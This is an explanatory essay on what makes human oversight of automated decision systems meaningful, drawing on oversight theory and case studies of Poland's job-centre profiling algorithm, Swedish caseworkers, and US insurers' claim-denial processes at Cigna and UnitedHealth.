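# What Makes Human Oversight of AI Meaningful: Accountability, Transparency, Autonomy and Fairness

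## What human oversight means and the four criteria for judging it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people monitor an AI system in use and can intervene in what it does or decides. Laws and ethics codes require it where software helps decide about jobs, benefits, credit, health or safety, on the assumption that a person will catch its errors. Often the person approves the output without properly checking it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, describes one such case. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt programme compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with the tax office's records, and a mismatch often led to a debt notice. Staff were formally required to review and validate the notices, but many processed them without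 a proper review because management's targets rewarded the number of notices rather than their accuracy. Robodebt matched data and was hardly AI in the modern sense, but the staff would have been in the same position if a machine-learning model had produced the notices.

Oversight like this is nominal. It exists on paper but cannot, or does not, change outcomes, and is commonly called rubber-stamping. *Humanwashing* (2026) is named for the further step of pointing to the human overseer to reassure everyone else.

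The overseer is the person whose job is to monitor the system and intervene. The affected person is the one whose benefit, loan or treatment depends on the output. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that oversight has to be deliberate. An organisation must appoint overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure, so a user does not become an overseer just by spotting an error. Their framework divides oversight among several roles. Some people correct single outputs in real time, others look for patterns over days or weeks and may have the model retrained, and compliance officers enforce laws and contracts.

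### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and lawyers say a human is "in the loop" when every decision requires that person's action, and "on the loop" when the person watches a running system and can step in. Some works, including *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), add a human "over the loop," who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) uses a causal test to distinguish a human in the loop from a human on the loop. The test is whether the process would still produce a decision without the human. If it would not, the human is a gate, which puts them in the loop. If it would, but the human could have prevented or changed the result, the human is a switch, which puts them on the loop. The two arrangements can look almost the same on screen. For example, one program acts once a clerk approves, while another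 acts after a minute unless the clerk objects. An influential scale of automation from 2000 places these at adjacent levels, five and six, but only the second program will act while the clerk is away.

The same person can hold several positions at once. In one of Baum and Laux's examples, a car asks its driver to confirm lane changes, which makes the driver a gate, and picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, which makes the driver a switch. The car also brakes in emergencies, too fast for anyone to correct, but somebody may have set the braking thresholds beforehand, a kind of influence they call anticipatory.

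Baum and Laux conclude from the causal test that, contrary to ordinary usage, having to approve every output does not make someone an overseer. Overseeing a process means supervising it from outside, with the ability to correct it. The approver is part of the process, because nothing comes out without their click. Since the process needs only the click, a person can do all it requires without judging any output. Baum and Laux reserve the word "overseer" for someone whom the organisation has systematically prepared, and who can consciously monitor the system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially.

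This is partly a matter of definition. An approver who reads each file and refuses the bad ones prevents harm as surely as a supervisor does. Baum and Laux accept that one person can fill both roles, but they consider the combination risky. Someone whose job is to keep cases moving has a reason not to stop them, and working with a tool every day makes it harder to stay critical of it. Where the front-line user is the only plausible overseer, they recommend that an independent person elsewhere in the organisation review the overall pattern. Moving the human outside the loop doesn't solve the problem by itself either. Citing Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the ironies of automation, they point out that a watcher has to stay alert without the engagement that comes from doing the work.

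So the argument does not rank one arrangement above the other. Its useful point is that a mandatory signature proves only that someone was present. Showing that this person oversaw anything requires separate evidence.

### From weapons control to AI law

The demand that human involvement be more than nominal took shape in the debate on autonomous weapons. Article 36, a British organisation that works for public scrutiny of weapons, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" and has circulated papers on it since 2013. The paper it presented to a United Nations meeting in Geneva (Article 36, 2016) starts from two premises. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control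 in any substantive sense. Robodebt had the same lack of substantive human control.

On this account, human control has four elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information about the aim, the technology and the context; timely human judgement with a chance to intervene; and accountability. The organisation left open how much of each is enough, so states still had to define the threshold for "meaningful" control.

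The vagueness of the phrase "meaningful human control" probably helped it gain support. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) explains that many governments welcomed the phrase because it left room for some autonomous functions, people without technical training understood it, and diplomats could avoid the old dispute over what "autonomy" means. The phrase was later applied to automated cars, recruitment software and medical robots, and philosophers built a theory on it with two conditions called tracking and tracing. The original list understandably has no element for the person affected by a decision, since the target of an airstrike cannot appeal. A standard for civilian life has to allow for appeals, because someone refused a loan can make one.

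In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including transparency, fairness, accountability, and human agency and oversight. The guidelines name human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command as ways to provide oversight. They therefore accept an arrangement that Baum and Laux do not count as oversight on its own.

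Legislators had called for human involvement even earlier. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law of 2016, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". Read literally, this restriction applies only if no human took part. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further by requiring that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems. Similar policies exist outside Europe. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 41 policy documents from around the world, in which Ben Green found calls to limit fully automated decisions and an emphasis on human discretion. Canada's directive on automated decision-making is one example. The British data protection regulator also insists that human input be meaningful.

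Whether a system is high-risk under the AI Act depends mainly on its use. The same language model may be high-risk when it sorts job applications but not when it sorts recipes. The category covers AI that serves as a safety component of a product, for example in robot-assisted surgery, and the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which can seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring among its examples. High-risk systems are legal, but they carry the strictest duties of any permitted use. Some duties fall on the provider, which develops the system, and others on the deployer, which uses it. These duties do not apply yet. Parliament and Council amended the Act in 2026, partly because technical standards were late. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which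 its research service updated in October 2026, now gives 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz and her co-authors, who come from computer science, law, philosophy and psychology, take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and from this they work out what a person needs beyond being present. They arrive at four conditions. The person needs causal power, meaning there is an action that would avert the risk; epistemic access, meaning they know of the risk and the action; self-control, meaning they are able to carry the action out; and fitting intentions, meaning they want to do so.

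Suppose a university uses software to rank applicants, and the software marks down everyone from schools that recently changed their grading scheme. An admissions officer's job is to catch such errors.

- Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The officer sees the error, is alert and wants to correct it, and types in a new ranking, but the offers go out from the old list. Sterz and colleagues call a control of this kind a pseudo-option.
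- Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation. The officer's corrections now count, but the screen displays a name and a score, and nothing on it reveals that the grading scheme changed.
- Self-control means that the officer can decide on any course open to them and follow it through. The officer has the authority and the full file, and cares about the result, but this is the four-hundredth file of a double shift and their attention has gone. A job can also be so uneventful that no normal person could stay attentive, in which case the fault lies with the job.
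- Fitting intentions are aims that suit the role. An able, well-informed and wide-awake officer may still not want to help, or may, as in an example from Sterz and colleagues, deliberately overwrite high rankings of people of colour.

When the British exams regulator Ofqual standardised school grades by algorithm in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied, so it clearly lacked causal power. Robodebt is harder to classify. The EDPS treats it as a failure of intentions, arguing that staff had the understanding and, in theory, the power to override the notices and lacked only the right aim. That label doesn't quite fit, because the staff's aim came from management's targets, and new clerks under the same targets would probably have behaved the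 same way. Sterz and colleagues allow for this by listing role conflicts, time pressure and badly designed jobs among the things that undermine the four conditions.

On their account, the first three conditions together are exactly what makes a person morally responsible, hence their slogan "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". An officer whose corrections have no effect, or who never saw the relevant fact, is therefore not morally responsible for the bad ranking, regardless of the job description.

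How much power or knowledge is sufficient depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for the admissions software it may be enough that the officer can disregard the ranking and report the problem. Sterz and colleagues leave "sufficient" vague on purpose, but this means that after any failure one can say some condition fell short. The list is therefore more useful for diagnosing what went wrong than for predicting what will work. The conditions also apply only to the overseer, so an admissions officer could meet all four while the applicants never learned why they were refused.

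### Accountability, transparency, autonomy and fairness

Four broader criteria also cover the other people involved: accountability, transparency, autonomy and fairness. Each term has more than one meaning, and much confusion comes from using evidence about one meaning to answer a question about another.

Accountability requires that someone with real power over the outcome explain it, face judgement on it and bear consequences. The first part is answerability, which Sterz and colleagues quote as "an obligation to explain and to justify" one's conduct. The last part is liability, such as a penalty, damages or the loss of a post. An agency that publishes a long explanation of a failure, but where nobody faces consequences, provides only answerability. Liability can also fall on the wrong person. Gaube and colleagues warn that responsibility may shift from designers and organisations to individual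 overseers, who then serve as scapegoats. The definition includes real power over the outcome to rule this out. Abbink and colleagues discuss the opposite failure, called responsibility gaps, in which so many people and components contributed to a harm that it is hard to hold any of them responsible.

Transparency means that each party has the information it needs to do its part. An overseer needs signs that a particular output may be wrong, such as a confidence estimate, a conflict with another source or a warning that the case is unlike the training data. Affected persons need to understand a decision well enough to challenge it. Auditors need logs and totals because some faults, such as a model refusing loans to women more often, cannot be detected from a single case. More explanation does not always help. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants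 for fictional patients. When a wrong machine recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately.

As a criterion of oversight, autonomy applies only to people, although in engineering the word usually describes how far a machine runs by itself. For the overseer, it means freedom to judge independently, which both psychological biases and employers can threaten. A person who has seen a high risk score tends to notice the facts that fit it, which is one reason some researchers propose that overseers form their own judgment before seeing the system's output. Another psychological threat is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough. Employers threaten autonomy when they make overseers afraid to disagree with the system. According to the EDPS, operators can exercise their agency only if they need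 not fear consequences for overriding it.

For the person affected by a decision, autonomy means being able to understand and contest it. *Safeguarding Autonomy* (2025) notes that European regulation often invokes autonomy without an agreed definition, though all theories of it share the idea of self-determination. *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (2022) also includes the ability to opt out of an automated decision.

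Fairness has an outcome sense, a procedural sense and an individual sense. Outcomes are fair when any differences between groups in treatment or error rates are justified. A procedure is fair when people can put their side and get mistakes corrected. The 2019 guidelines cover both; the law firm Freshfields summarises them as saying that AI should be fair "both substantively and procedurally". The less familiar individual sense concerns people a rule gets wrong even though it is accurate on average and equally accurate for every group. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) argues that a decision-maker must first rule out the possibility that the person is an exception, with an effort that matches the risk of harm. The person is owed this check, though not a favourable decision. In a welfare office, that might mean a second look at someone whose hardship left no documents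 behind.

Adding a human does not necessarily make a decision fairer. Baum and Laux cite experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which people formally made the decisions, but algorithmic risk scores changed those decisions and in some cases made them less fair.

The table turns the criteria into questions that one can put to any case.

| Criterion | Questions |
|---|---|
| Accountability | Who had the power to change the outcome, and did they have to explain it? Did that person or organisation bear any consequence when it was wrong? |
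| Transparency | Could the overseer see enough to recognise a wrong output? Did the affected person learn that a system was involved, and why it produced this result? Could an auditor check the records? |
| Autonomy | Could the overseer form an independent view and disagree without penalty? Could the affected person contest the decision before someone free to change it? |
| Fairness | Did errors fall more heavily on one group without justification? Could people put their side and have mistakes corrected? Did anyone consider whether this person was an exception? |

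These questions are about practice, and documents will not answer them. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*, contrast two ways to examine oversight. One is a checklist, with items such as whether a stop button exists and whether the overseer has heard of overtrust. The other is an empirical test of whether the oversight works. The admissions officer with the pseudo-option would pass many checklists. Meaningful oversight satisfies the four criteria in practice, to a degree that fits the stakes, so a benefit cut needs an appeals procedure even though a film recommendation does not.

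The criteria sometimes conflict. If an organisation requires overseers to write a report after every override, accountability improves, and the overseers may well become more attentive. But agreeing with the system then requires no extra work, while disagreeing takes half an hour and an awkward conversation. An overseer with a strong suspicion but no clear explanation may let the output stand, which reduces the overseer's autonomy. Sterz and colleagues raise this possibility but don't measure it, though the incentive is easy to see. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* contains a partial remedy, which is to review agreements as well as disagreements. This removes the extra burden on dissent but requires more staff time for reviews.

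### Meaningful and effective oversight

Many authors use "meaningful" and "effective" interchangeably. Sterz and colleagues note this in a footnote and write only about effectiveness. The EDPS defines the words separately. Meaningful oversight is "active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions", rather than a formality or symbolic gesture, and it puts the person in a position to monitor substantively. Effective oversight has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes by preventing or mitigating harm, promoting fairness and making decisions better, more reliable and more accountable. The first definition focuses more on the person's position and the second more on results. But both depend on better decisions, and it is hard to imagine oversight that would clearly meet one definition and fail the other.

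Article 36 preferred "meaningful" to "effective" or "sufficient" because the word derives from a principle, whereas the other two are driven by outcomes. In a later paper, *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), the organisation added that "meaningful" arguably brings in concerns about dignity, and that "sufficient" suggests a minimum.

Oversight is effective if it measurably reduces the likelihood or severity of harm, which is also how Gaube and colleagues assess it. Meaningful oversight is a broader concept. A bank might oversee its credit model effectively, with a back-office team that catches most of the model's mistakes, yet give refused applicants no reason and nobody to turn to. A measure can also make good oversight look poor. The override rate, the share of outputs that overseers change or reject, may be close to zero because nobody is looking, or because a careful person looked and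 the system was right. Baum and Laux point out that an overseer who watches without intervening is still useful, since they would have stopped a defective output.

The choice of word reflects a disagreement about why a human should be involved at all. One view is that oversight matters only for its results, so a human should be kept if they make decisions safer and more accurate, and otherwise replaced with a better safeguard. Sterz and colleagues adopt a version of this view for their analysis, though they grant that other aims are possible. Abbink and colleagues point out that there may even be a duty to replace human operators when machines promise to protect people's interests better, for instance by reducing road accidents, since a self-driving car does not get drunk.

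The other view is that having a human make the decision has value apart from the results, at least when the decision affects someone's rights. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) traces this view partly to the "object formula" in the law of human dignity, which forbids treating people as mere objects for the goals of others. On this argument, fully automated decisions come close to treating people this way because they usually take in no further information about the person and their situation.

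That last step is a weak defence of human judgement for its own sake. A future system might consider far more about a person than a hurried clerk does, and the paper concedes that human officials also treat people as numbers when they work with such data. The stronger form of the view is that applicants should be recognised, which requires that someone who can grasp what a refusal means to them has considered it. That claim does not depend on error rates. But it does not support nominal oversight, because a clerk who signs notices without reading them does not recognise the applicants.

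The two views therefore agree about Robodebt. They disagree about the conscientious human who has time, information and authority but still makes more mistakes than the machine would. Someone who cares only about results will take that person out of the decision, while someone who values human judgement in itself may keep them, but then has to say how many additional wrong refusals or missed diagnoses are acceptable.

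## Job-centre clerks and the profiling algorithm in Poland

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help each person could apply for. A clerk interviewed each person and could change the result. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, found that the clerks were critical of the algorithm but still reluctant to overrule it. Automation bias therefore cannot fully explain their reluctance, and the case is useful mainly for showing how an organisation can put pressure on its overseers.

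The program grew out of a shortage of places on training courses, in subsidised jobs and on similar schemes. When the labour ministry began work on it in 2012, Poland had more than two million unemployed people, and fewer than 13 in every 100 had got such a place the previous year. The law gave priority to certain groups, but these covered about 90% of the unemployed (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025, *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*), so in effect the clerks chose who got the places. Policy-makers considered the clerks' choices arbitrary and complained of "creaming", which means favouring the people who are easiest to find jobs for. They promised that an algorithm would make the choice objective and uniform.

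### The questionnaire and the three profiles

The program was a simple points system without machine learning. Eight of its 24 questions drew on data the job centre already held, such as age, sex, education, disability and length of unemployment. For the other 16, the clerk questioned the person and ticked preset answers on the screen. Each answer carried between 0 and 8 points, with more points for people who seemed harder to employ. The program assigned the points to two variables, "distance from the labour market" and "readiness" to enter it. It then multiplied the sums by coefficients and compared the result with fixed boundaries to suggest a profile.

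One of the questions about attitude was what the person would do to improve their chances, and the possible answers included moving house, going abroad and taking a job without a contract. The ministry's handbook for clerks classed every answer except a refusal to do anything as a sign of openness. Polish law requires a written employment contract, so willingness to work illegally counted in a person's favour.

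| Profile | Supposed employment potential | What it opened | What it closed or required |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Highest | Job placement, and in justified cases other help such as a subsidy to start a business | Most other programmes, unless the job centre made an exception |
| II | Average | The full range, including placement, career advice, training and subsidised work | People who refused to cooperate could lose their registration and entitlements |
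| III | Lowest | Two optional programmes and outsourced services, where the local job centre offered them | All regular programmes, along with the duty to take part in them |

*Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018) reports that about a third of the unemployed were assigned to profile III. Job centres hardly ever ran the optional programmes, so most of these people got no offer. Clerks met some of them only twice a year, but met people in profile II as often as once a week. Poland's Supreme Audit Office later concluded that the lack of support had helped to entrench unemployment in this group.

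Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found in ministry documents that officials tuned the formula to divide unemployed people roughly 20–60–20 among the three profiles, and later retuned it to 15–70–15 without telling the public. The ministry expected this change to affect the profiles of more than a tenth of the unemployed. Nobody had based the profiles on a study of what unemployed people needed.

### Why clerks rarely changed a profile

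The program only made a suggestion, and the clerk made the final choice. Clerks could accept the suggestion with no further effort, but to change it they had to type a justification, and the software displayed a reminder, highlighted in green, that the system registers all changes. The handbook told clerks they could change the suggestion when a person's attitude did not match their answers. This advice was about catching applicants who lied, and it gave clerks little help in recognising the algorithm's mistakes.

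The ministry reported in a 2015 letter to the heads of job centres that clerks had changed 0.58% of profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"), report that in the first half-year 51.7% of clerks did not change a single profile, and in 32% of job centres no clerk changed any. Corrections probably became more common later, but they stayed below 4%.

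One reason was workload. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each clerk. The average interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the clerk had to ask, and in 2015 most interviews took no more than four minutes. With interviews that short, writing even a brief justification adds significantly to the time each case takes.

Another reason was fear of attracting attention. The EDPS reports that clerks had too little training and no clear rules on when to override, and that some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Their fear is understandable. Job centres belong to local government, so the ministry could not simply give them orders and relied on legislation and software to influence them. In 2015 it noted as an achievement that the algorithm had reduced the differences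 between clerks' decisions. Officials who valued this consistency probably saw frequent overrides as a return to the job centres' old habits.

Accepting the algorithm's result could also suit the clerk. One clerk told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, "I don't have to take care of them", referring to people in profile III. This left more time for people the clerk could help. Staff tended to believe that most people in profile III had registered only to get free health insurance.

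The EDPS uses the Polish case to illustrate the mistaken assumption that operators have appropriate means to override a system. This seems slightly off, because the software had an override function and about half of the clerks had used it at least once. The problem was more the burden that using it placed on them. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) makes a related criticism of earlier research, which had focused on overseers' cognitive limits. It finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shaped what the Polish clerks did.

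### Open and hidden resistance

Some clerks corrected the algorithm openly. In 2019 Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues surveyed one clerk at each of 190 job centres and asked what they did when a result seemed wrong. Of these clerks, 18% said they always corrected it and 40% said they usually did. Another 9% corrected it about half the time, 24% usually left it alone, and 9% never changed it.

Clerks could also influence the result without overriding it, because they decided which answers to tick. One question, about what made it difficult for the person to take up work, had 22 preset answers. Neither homelessness nor a criminal record was among them, although both came up repeatedly in interviews. Faced with a homeless person, some clerks ticked the nearest available answer, such as "too much competition" or a lack of job-search skills. Others looked for an additional problem that was on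 the list, such as poor health. Still others made sure the person ended up in profile III whatever the score.

The official count of overrides leaves out cases where clerks steered the result through the answers, so it understates how much human judgement went into the profiles. This hidden judgement did not always protect the jobseeker. A clerk who put a homeless person in profile III may have been right that an ordinary training course would be useless to them. But the person still lost access to nearly all help, and there was no record of the real reason.

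### What an override rate can show

An override rate of 0.58% looks like proof of rubber-stamping, but on its own it is not. Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the overseer catches and corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly changes. Overrides consist of the errors caught and the correct outputs spoiled:

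override rate = e·d + (1 − e)·f

The errors left after oversight are those that the overseer missed, plus those that the overseer introduced:

remaining error = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)·f

Without oversight the error rate would be *e*. Oversight lowers it only if e·d is greater than (1 − e)·f, that is, if the overseer corrects more outputs than they spoil.

The override rate depends on three unknowns, so very different situations can produce the same rate. The values of *e*, *d* and *f* in this table are illustrative and do not come from Polish data.

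| | System's error rate (*e*) | Errors caught (*d*) | Correct outputs changed (*f*) | Override rate | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber stamp | 10% | 5% | 0.09% | 0.58% | 9.6% |
| Excellent checking | 0.6% | 90% | 0.04% | 0.58% | 0.1% |

Suppose each system profiles 100,000 people. In the rubber-stamp case, the system puts 10,000 people in the wrong profile, and the clerks correct 500 of these errors and wrongly change about 80 correct results. With excellent checking, the system puts 600 people in the wrong profile, and the clerks correct 540 of these errors and wrongly change about 40 correct results. The ministry would see about 580 changes in both cases.

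The override rate sets an upper limit on how many errors the Polish clerks corrected, because every correction is an override. At a rate of 0.58%, they corrected at most 58 errors in every 10,000 profiles. If the algorithm was wrong in, say, 5% of cases, at least 442 of the resulting 500 errors remained.

A high override rate does not prove good oversight either. In *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) studied Swedish job centres, where an algorithm predicts people's chances of finding work and recommends either independent job search or a support programme. In 2022 caseworkers overrode the recommendation in about 13.5% of cases, more than twenty times the early Polish rate. Jobseekers chose a time slot without knowing which caseworker they would meet, so each caseworker saw a roughly comparable mix of people. Rambjer could therefore use later employment records to compare the caseworkers'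 decisions with what the algorithm alone would have done.

Only 20% of the caseworkers were better than the algorithm at identifying people who would find work without help. Employment was also lower among jobseekers whose caseworkers deviated from the algorithm more often. Judged by employment, the caseworkers seem to have made more decisions worse than better. Rambjer doubts that poor prediction fully explains this, because caseworkers judged fairly well when the reason they gave for deviating was a high chance of finding work. They may have been pursuing other aims, in which case whether an override was a mistake depends on the aim used to judge it.

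### Which explanation fits Poland

The Polish evidence is rougher than the Swedish, but most of it suggests that clerks rubber-stamped the algorithm's results. In the 2019 survey, a third of the clerks said that they usually or always left a result alone when it seemed wrong. The survey relies on clerks' own accounts of their work, but they had no obvious reason to exaggerate how often they did this.

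In almost a third of job centres, clerks did not change a single profile. Even a small job centre with ten interviews a day would hold about 1,250 in half a year, and at the national rate its clerks would change about seven profiles. One job centre might have no changes by chance, but it is very unlikely that so many would. Local policy more likely explains the difference between job centres, which fits the reports of managers who prohibited overrides.

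For the clerks' checking to have been excellent, the algorithm would have had to be excellent too. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues examined the formula and found unreliable data, a misapplied psychometric model and mathematics adjusted to fit prior assumptions. They did not calculate an error rate, and it is not obvious how anyone could, since the law required only that help suit the person's needs. But an error rate as low as 0.6% would be very surprising for a tool built this way.

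The ministry expected the retuned formula to move more than 10% of people to a different profile. If it did, and each person had only one right profile, then at least one version of the formula was wrong about each person who moved, so the two versions' error rates must add up to more than 10%. If the first version was wrong in only 0.6% of cases, the second was wrong in more than 9%. Clerks changed fewer than 4% of profiles, so they would have missed more than half of the second version's errors. On this rough calculation, the clerks' checking could have been excellent in at most one of the two periods.

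A direct test would not have been difficult. Experienced counsellors could have reassessed a random sample of people, with enough time and without seeing the suggested profile. The ministry could then have counted how often clerks had let a wrong profile stand.

### Autonomy and the other criteria

Polish clerks could form their own view, at least when the interview was long enough. They met the person and already distrusted the algorithm, so training them to be more sceptical of machines would have achieved little. But they could not act on their view without extra work, a logged entry and possibly a conflict with their manager. This is consistent with what Sterz and colleagues worry about in mandatory override reports, although the Polish evidence does not separate the effect of the written justification from that of the workload. It might have been fairer to require clerks to give a short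 reason for every placement in profile III, whether they accepted the algorithm's suggestion or changed it.

More freedom for clerks would not necessarily have helped the unemployed, however. One manager told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska about "picking raisins", which meant giving places to the most employable people because good placement figures earned the job centre bonuses. Under those incentives, clerks with more freedom might have done this more often. The ministry was trying to solve a real problem when it sought to standardise their decisions. An overseer's autonomy is worth protecting only if the overseer has a reason to use it for the affected person's benefit, or if that person can object when the overseer doesn't.

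The unemployed had no way to object, because the rules included no appeal against a profile. Some people did not know that they had one. The ministry advised clerks to conceal the preset answers, and people could not see which ones the clerk ticked. The ministry argued that applicants would otherwise tailor their answers to get better help. That concern is reasonable for a questionnaire about attitudes and might justify keeping the points for each answer secret, but it does not explain why people could not check the recorded answers or learn the result. Clerks also had too little information. According to the EDPS, the way the system presented its results made it hard for them to judge whether a result suited the individual.

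The Panoptykon Foundation (2016), a Polish watchdog group, argued that using data such as disability and place of residence led to discrimination. The concern is plausible, since the people who seemed hardest to employ got the least help. The ministry had no basis for saying that help for profile III would be wasted and that scarce places should go to others, because it had never estimated people's chances of finding work, let alone how much a programme would improve them. People with unusual circumstances depended on a clerk willing to override the result or alter the answers.

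Accountability was misplaced because clerks had to explain themselves whenever they disagreed with the algorithm, while the officials who had set its boundaries kept the formula secret.

### How the system ended

Two courts changed this. In summer 2015 the Panoptykon Foundation asked the ministry to disclose the algorithm. The ministry refused, the foundation sued, and in April 2016 an administrative court ruled that the formula was public information.

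In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal found the profiling rules unconstitutional. The constitutional right to privacy requires an act of parliament to regulate how the state processes personal data, but the minister had listed the types of data in a regulation, and the questionnaire modified even that list. The government withdrew profiling in 2019.

The Tribunal's objection was procedural, and parliament could have met it by moving the list of data into the statute. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur point out that this would have left the gaps between the law and the algorithm. The short interviews, the warning on the screen and the managers' bans on overrides would also have remained.

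## Insurance doctors and algorithm-assisted denials in the United States

Unlike the Polish clerks, who met the people they profiled, doctors who work for American health insurers refuse payment for the care of patients they never see. At one large insurer, according to its own records and former staff, doctors refused payment without opening the patient's file.

American insurers usually pay only for care they consider "medically necessary", which roughly means that the patient's condition justifies it. They check this through utilisation review, which may take place before treatment, as prior authorisation, during a stay in a hospital or nursing home, or after the bill arrives. Refusals on medical grounds are more restricted than approvals, because many states require a company doctor to review the case first. According to ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, the insurer's staff usually enter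 the claim into the system, a nurse screens it, and a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, reviews it. Regulators expect the medical director to examine the patient's records and the coverage policy and then use medical expertise. Processing a refusal this way can cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, used to pay many cheap claims without checking them.

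### Cigna's PxDx process

PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", let Cigna's doctors issue those refusals quickly. Cigna listed the tests and procedures it would accept for each diagnosis. Software flagged claims that did not match the list, and medical directors signed the refusals in batches. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. According to an internal spreadsheet, one medical director refused 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, and two others refused more than 80,000 and 63,000.

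Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. The company also pointed out that these reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. That point is fair, though patients may still have to pay the bill.

The claim about speeding up payment is harder to believe. In 2014 Cigna was paying for a certain nerve test without reviewing any claims. It added the test to the PxDx list after an internal presentation estimated that doing so would lead to more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million. Much of the other evidence comes from anonymous former employees, but Alan Muney, the doctor who developed the system, said openly that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

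In Baum and Laux's terms, the medical director was a gate: Cigna needed the signature and nothing else.

### What a doctor can read in 1.2 seconds

Adults read English non-fiction at an average of about 238 words a minute, according to the psychologist Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of reading studies. At that speed, a person can read about five words in 1.2 seconds. One former Cigna doctor described a faster pace of 50 claims in ten seconds, which leaves time to read less than one word per claim.

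The next table applies longer review times to 300,000 claims. It assumes that a full-time doctor works about 330 hours in two months.

| Time per claim | Words read | Total time for 300,000 claims | Full-time doctors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 5 | 100 hours | Fewer than 1 |
| 1 minute | 238 | 5,000 hours | About 15 |
| 5 minutes | 1,190 | 25,000 hours | About 76 |

Muney defended the process as a low-cost way to identify claims that Cigna had every right to refuse. On this view, the medical judgement was made when the list was drawn up, so a claim that did not match it needed no further thought. Baum and Laux would call this anticipatory influence. It is a reasonable way to handle some errors, such as duplicate bills, which can be spotted without a doctor. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, automatically blocks payment of wrongly coded claims,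 but it does not use that system to refuse payment on medical grounds.

Refusals on medical grounds are different because they can depend on facts that are not in the claim. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had persistent bone pain, and his doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D. A blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not medically necessary. The medical director responsible for the 121,000 refusals signed the letter. The reason for the test was in van Terheyden's medical record, which the PxDx process did not require anyone to open.

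Access to the patient's file therefore matters more than the time spent, since a doctor who spends ten minutes looking only at a procedure code still knows nothing about the patient. A reviewer has to read the treating doctor's request, the relevant notes and the coverage rule. If these come to 600 words, reading them takes two and a half minutes, not counting time to think. Some cases need much less time and others need an hour, so a legal minimum would be crude, and a reviewer could meet it by leaving the file open on a screen without reading it.

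A longer review also does not guarantee real consideration. An average of 1.2 seconds rules it out for most cases, but five minutes only makes it possible. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor reviewed his case and upheld the refusal because his records showed no previously documented deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without the test.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

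The dispute over UnitedHealth's nH Predict involves a less direct influence. The tool estimates, among other things, how long a patient will need in a skilled nursing facility after leaving the hospital. naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, uses it for members of Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide Medicare benefits.

*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) summarises the complaint, which patients and families filed in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs allege that the company used the tool in place of doctors to end coverage. Potter, a critic of the industry, also describes internal documents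 that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length. If managers enforced that target, staff had a strong reason to follow the tool whatever they thought of it.

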